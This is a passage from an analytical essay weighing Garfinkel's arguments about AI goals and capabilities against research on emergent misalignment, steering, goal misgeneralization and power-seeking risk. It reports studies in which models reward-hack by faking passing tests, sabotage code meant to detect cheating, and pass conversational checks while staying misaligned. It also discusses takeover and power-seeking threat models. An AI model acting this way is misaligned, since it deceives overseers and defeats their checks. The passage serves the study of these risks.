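| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

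In several models, conduct got considerably worse while test scores hardly moved, which is roughly what Ngo's version of the thesis would predict for post-training. The last column weakens this evidence somewhat, because most of the models also began to ramble or misunderstand questions more often, and the misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case. Its abilities and coherence stayed almost the same, and its average shift was small, but its shift in deception was 0.425. This result still needs some care because the models already had deception rates between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may only mean that the fine-tuning method reached less of that model's unusual design.

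The effect is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Training these eight models on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions, although it did increase discrimination on the larger test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds it brittle, and concludes that some of it may come from superficial features of the training data and the choice of test.

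Emergent misalignment suggests that a developer may be unable to change one part of a model's conduct without disturbing the rest, even if the developer can change its conduct without damaging its abilities. When Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, the model also became hostile to humanity. A goal slot would have to be separate from the model's abilities and also allow one part of its conduct to be changed without affecting the others.

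Pretraining seems to influence how misalignment spreads after narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This worked even with models that had only been pretrained. Pretraining therefore does more than supply neutral ability for later training to direct, though a successful prediction doesn't establish what caused the answers.

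*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tried to edit the broad misalignment out of fine-tuned models while keeping the narrow behaviour within five percentage points of its original rate. The result missed this requirement by 90.2 points, and no edit substantially improved alignment while preserving the narrow behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the two are entangled than it appears, because the narrow behaviour was measured on the same alignment scale as the broad kind. An edit that made the model better behaved would therefore tend to count as destroying the narrow behaviour, a flaw the paper acknowledges.

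All these experiments measure answers to questions. A model that recommends violence might be playing a villain, repeating a style it has picked up, or, conceivably, expressing something it would pursue for its own sake. Only the last would be a final goal in Bostrom's sense, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which is happening.

### Changing traits from the inside

Researchers can also alter a model's conduct without further training. In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues monitored and controlled character traits through a model's internal activity, and checked its general ability while doing so. In the simplest form of the basic technique, called activation steering, researchers record the network's activity on text that shows some feature and on similar text that does not, then subtract the second average from the first. They multiply the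 difference by a chosen strength and add it back while the model is writing. If goals and capabilities were cleanly separate, raising the multiplier would change only the intended feature.

Steering a model towards a concept usually affects its other abilities too. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of steering, prompting and fine-tuning on two small Google models. They measured how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept, and tracked side effects on knowledge, mathematics, fluency, safety and other qualities. Stronger steering generally did more harm to these qualities. One of the most effective methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened eleven rescaled measures of side effects by an average of 0.12. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing its direction removed or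 reversed the gain, which suggests that the concepts and the abilities depend on some of the same mechanisms in the model. Yang and colleagues steered towards general concepts, however, and character traits might behave differently.

Telling the model in words what to do gave the best balance between expressing the concept strongly and limiting side effects. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing larger side effects. In a sense, then, the owner of the paperclip factory could type a goal into any modern chatbot. But the model would receive that goal as a request, and how it treats requests depends on its training.

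## Which goals training produces, and whether faults are noticed in time

Garfinkel draws an optimistic conclusion from the way goals and capabilities develop together. If a system is acquiring a bad goal, its developers should see signs of it while the system is still too weak to do much harm. In his example, developers train a house-cleaning robot in simulation and reward it only for removing dust. Cushions are full of dust, so the robot learns to rip them up. The developers didn't foresee this, but they would easily notice it, and nobody would sell such a robot.

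In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, his question thread on the EA Forum, Garfinkel expects them to discover the mistake long before the simulated robot learns to take over the world, and probably before it learns to turn a door knob.

### The deadline picture

Garfinkel mostly rejects the classic story, in which AI becomes more capable regardless of progress on alignment, and researchers have to work out how to give it good goals before it becomes superintelligent. A company that can't stop its robot from destroying the furniture has no product to release until somebody does the missing alignment work.

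The same applies to many jobs that nobody can score with a formula. No one can write a rule that measures how good a city plan is, so Garfinkel thinks sane people won't build an AI city planner until AI systems can learn what people prefer. One way to teach them this is to train a reward model on people's judgements and use it to score the system. Since so many useful products need methods like this, he finds it hard to imagine that companies could build a world-destroying paperclip maximiser before they could use these methods fairly well.

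This came true in part, since chatbot developers do rely heavily on people's ratings. But they also train models to program by running automatic tests that people wrote by hand. Developers have kept using crude rules wherever those rules produce something useful enough to sell. The robot's fault holds up progress because it is visible and ruins the product, but some faults are hidden and leave the product usable.

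### What a disaster would still need

Garfinkel accepts that people could still build a catastrophic system by accident, but he thinks two things would both have to be true:

- (a) Training methods that look promising still produce systems that would kill everyone.
- (b) People don't notice that these methods have serious problems until they have built such a system.

He is sceptical of both. He thinks a method that learns from human preferences would have to go terribly wrong to produce a system willing to commit mass murder, though he admits that arguments about inner misalignment may count against this intuition. On (b), he would expect people to catch some failed or fairly harmless attempts at deception first if a method tended to make systems deceptive.

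Garfinkel's confidence depends on gradual progress. In the classic story, a system looks harmless at the start of a single decisive training run and takes over the world at the end. He instead pictures countless training runs over several years, producing systems of middling ability for many different jobs. Each run is a chance to find faults in the methods. He thinks the risk would be higher if progress came in a sudden jump.

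He also allows for an exception, in which a system is good enough to pass inspection but still unsafe. Suppose developers have learned to train an AI city planner on people's judgements. Its plans look excellent, but the values it has learned differ slightly from the residents'. Nobody sees an obvious fault like the shredded cushions, so the city puts it to work, and the difference might not matter until the planner controls a great deal.

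The exception makes it harder to treat (a) and (b) as separate hurdles. The chance of a disaster of this kind is:

*P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b given a)*

Suppose (a) and (b) each have a 5% chance of being true, to use invented numbers. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But a method looks promising partly because nobody has seen it fail badly, so if it does produce dangerous systems, its faults are probably hard to see. If the chance of (b) given (a) is therefore 50%, the chance of both is 2.5%, ten times as high.

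When someone in the thread asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, Garfinkel answered 0.1% to 1%. He thought this was low among people who work on long-term AI risks, but "more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern". He had said in the interview that his estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude, so a reader inferred that it used to be 1% to 10%. The reader proposed a rule of thumb of about 10% for people who find the classic arguments convincing, and about 1% for people who don't but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found this reasonable, but added that the classic arguments may support a substantially higher number for someone who accepts them.

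Another reader agreed that goals and capabilities develop together but didn't think this weakened Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument much. They worried that a system would seem aligned throughout training and turn out not to be once it was extremely powerful. No training environment can reproduce the situation of being the most powerful agent on Earth.

Garfinkel replied that alignment could be very hard and accidents could still be rare, provided that people who don't know how to make a safe city planner also don't unwittingly make a deadly one, so the difficulty of alignment isn't quite the right question. This is true, but whether accidents are rare then depends almost entirely on whether people can tell a safe system from a deadly one. Years of work with weaker systems would give them practice, but wouldn't show them how a system behaves when it has the same opportunities to do harm as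 the final one.

### When developers can't reach the goal they want

A comment in the thread used Garfinkel's own premise to argue against him. If developers could give a system any goal they liked, disaster would happen only if they failed to work out the right one. But if the development process ties goals to capabilities, they might know which goal they want and find that every method that can produce a powerful system gives it a different one. Humanity would then have to refrain from building something it knew how to build, which might be a hard coordination problem and would bring back a kind of deadline.

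Garfinkel conceded the point but said he wasn't too worried. If people knew that the only superintelligence they could build was a murderous one, no sane person would have a reason to build it. He could think of two main ways in which it might happen anyway:

- States might develop something like a paperclip maximiser as a doomsday weapon, to deter their enemies. But using it would probably be even more suicidal than using nuclear weapons, and it would be hard to convince an enemy that it worked. Someone would also have to use it, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that this is unlikely in any given year.
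- The technology might spread until a group that wanted to end the world got hold of it. But at first it would probably take enormous resources and many skilled engineers. Very few people want to destroy the world, and states would have unusually strong reasons to stop them.

In both stories, people know that the machine is deadly. A company that finds a worrying but uncertain fault has less reason to stop, especially if it thinks a less careful rival will go ahead. One reader pointed out that whoever builds an AI willing to amass power may gain a large advantage, because it can do more than one that holds back. Self-preservation is a weaker reason not to build a machine when the chance that it will kill you seems to be 2% and the profits are huge than when death is certain. Garfinkel also doesn't expect several badly misaligned systems to keep one another in check. He compares people in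 that situation to endangered gorillas, who shouldn't count on human wars to save them.

The same commenter also questioned the premise, because GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, seemed closer to a system that gets its capabilities first and its goal later. Garfinkel wasn't sure he understood, but he replied that if GPT-3 has a goal, it is to produce text that would be unsurprising to find on the internet, and that training gave it both this goal and the ability to achieve it. He said that turning it into a better-than-human novelist would mean changing both, and would probably also take progress in alignment, since nobody can write a formula for the quality of a novel.

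This is a fair description of GPT-3, but it doesn't fully answer the comment, because much of the novelist's skill would still come from pretraining. Someone else suggested that GPT-3 could talk about human values as well as anything else, so better language models might help solve the alignment problem. That may be true, but a system can describe human values well without sharing them, which is one of the possibilities Bostrom's thesis was meant to allow.

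### Why training might favour dangerous goals

The best replies to Garfinkel give reasons why training would produce bad goals, rather than counting possible ones. In the 2021 discussion mentioned earlier, Richard Ngo suggested that many different training environments might push a system towards similar goals, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom had argued that agents with many different goals would seek resources as a means to them, while Ngo's claim is about which goals agents learn.

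This could happen if a means turns into an end. An agent that trains on thousands of varied tasks may find that gathering resources helps with nearly all of them. Training then reinforces the habit so often that the agent comes to seek resources for their own sake, much as some people start saving for a house and end up loving money. It could also happen less directly. Rich environments might reward ambitious long-term planning, and so produce agents with various large final goals. These agents could then work out for themselves that resources would help.

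Training can't teach an agent to gather resources if the environment contains none, or if gathering them doesn't help the agent earn reward. What the agent learns may also be narrow, so an agent that learns to collect gold coins in a game may not try to get money outside it. Developers can also penalise greedy behaviour when they see it, so the claim is strongest for kinds of power-seeking that they don't recognise or that they reward by mistake.

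Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case for risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced capabilities (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
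4. Some of the misaligned ones seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Earlier writers relied on the orthogonality thesis where Carlsmith uses the third premise, which he supports with claims about training. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Even if they reward exactly the right thing, training selects for any system that scores well, and such a system could have other goals. The phrase "look attractive to use" also covers Garfinkel's city planner. Garfinkel, one of the report's reviewers, gave an estimate below 1%, so his view had not changed much since 2020.

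Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that a system's eventual goals have only a loose and unpredictable connection to what its training rewarded. Their example is our evolved taste for sugar, which is so strong that people invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them, a result few would have predicted from evolution's "training" alone.

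The analogy with evolution is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from the training objective, but much weaker evidence that the result would be fatal or that developers couldn't steer it. No one inspected humans as they evolved or changed their environment to correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that inspection won't help enough, because methods that work on a system too weak to escape must also work the first time they are used on one that could. This is also the dispute over Garfinkel's second condition.

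### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Garfinkel remarked that when AI systems fail in unfamiliar settings, they mostly just look incompetent. Such failures are easy to spot and rarely dangerous. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a clear exception in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

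The researchers could not have seen this from the training scores, because "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. Once they knew about the problem, they could greatly reduce it by placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels. The experiment gives some support to both sides. The agent was competent and had learned the wrong thing, but a simple test exposed the problem and a small change to the training data mostly fixed it.

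Another of their experiments is close to Ngo's first route. An agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up was always useful. When the researchers provided plenty of keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. It behaved as though it had come to value keys for their own sake, although wanting keys in a small maze is very different from wanting power.

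*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used a large language model and more realistic training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

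The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also did worse on tests unrelated to cheating at programming. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This resembles the emergent misalignment that other teams produced with insecure code, but here it came from reinforcement learning on tasks a company had actually used.

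The researchers' attempt to repair the model bears most directly on Garfinkel's exception. They gave it ordinary safety training, in which it learned from ratings of its answers in conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on some tasks where it had to act on its own, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

A different repair worked much better. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The same behaviour led to different results depending on how the instructions described it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply draws a goal from a huge list. Developers may also have more control over what a model learns than the reward alone would suggest. But the researchers made cheating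 more likely through the documents and their choice of tasks, so the study is poor evidence of how often this would happen by accident.

Experiments like these also can't show how many faults developers miss in practice. A model that passed every inspection while keeping a dangerous goal would produce no incident to report, so a list of faults people caught will always make detection look better than it is.
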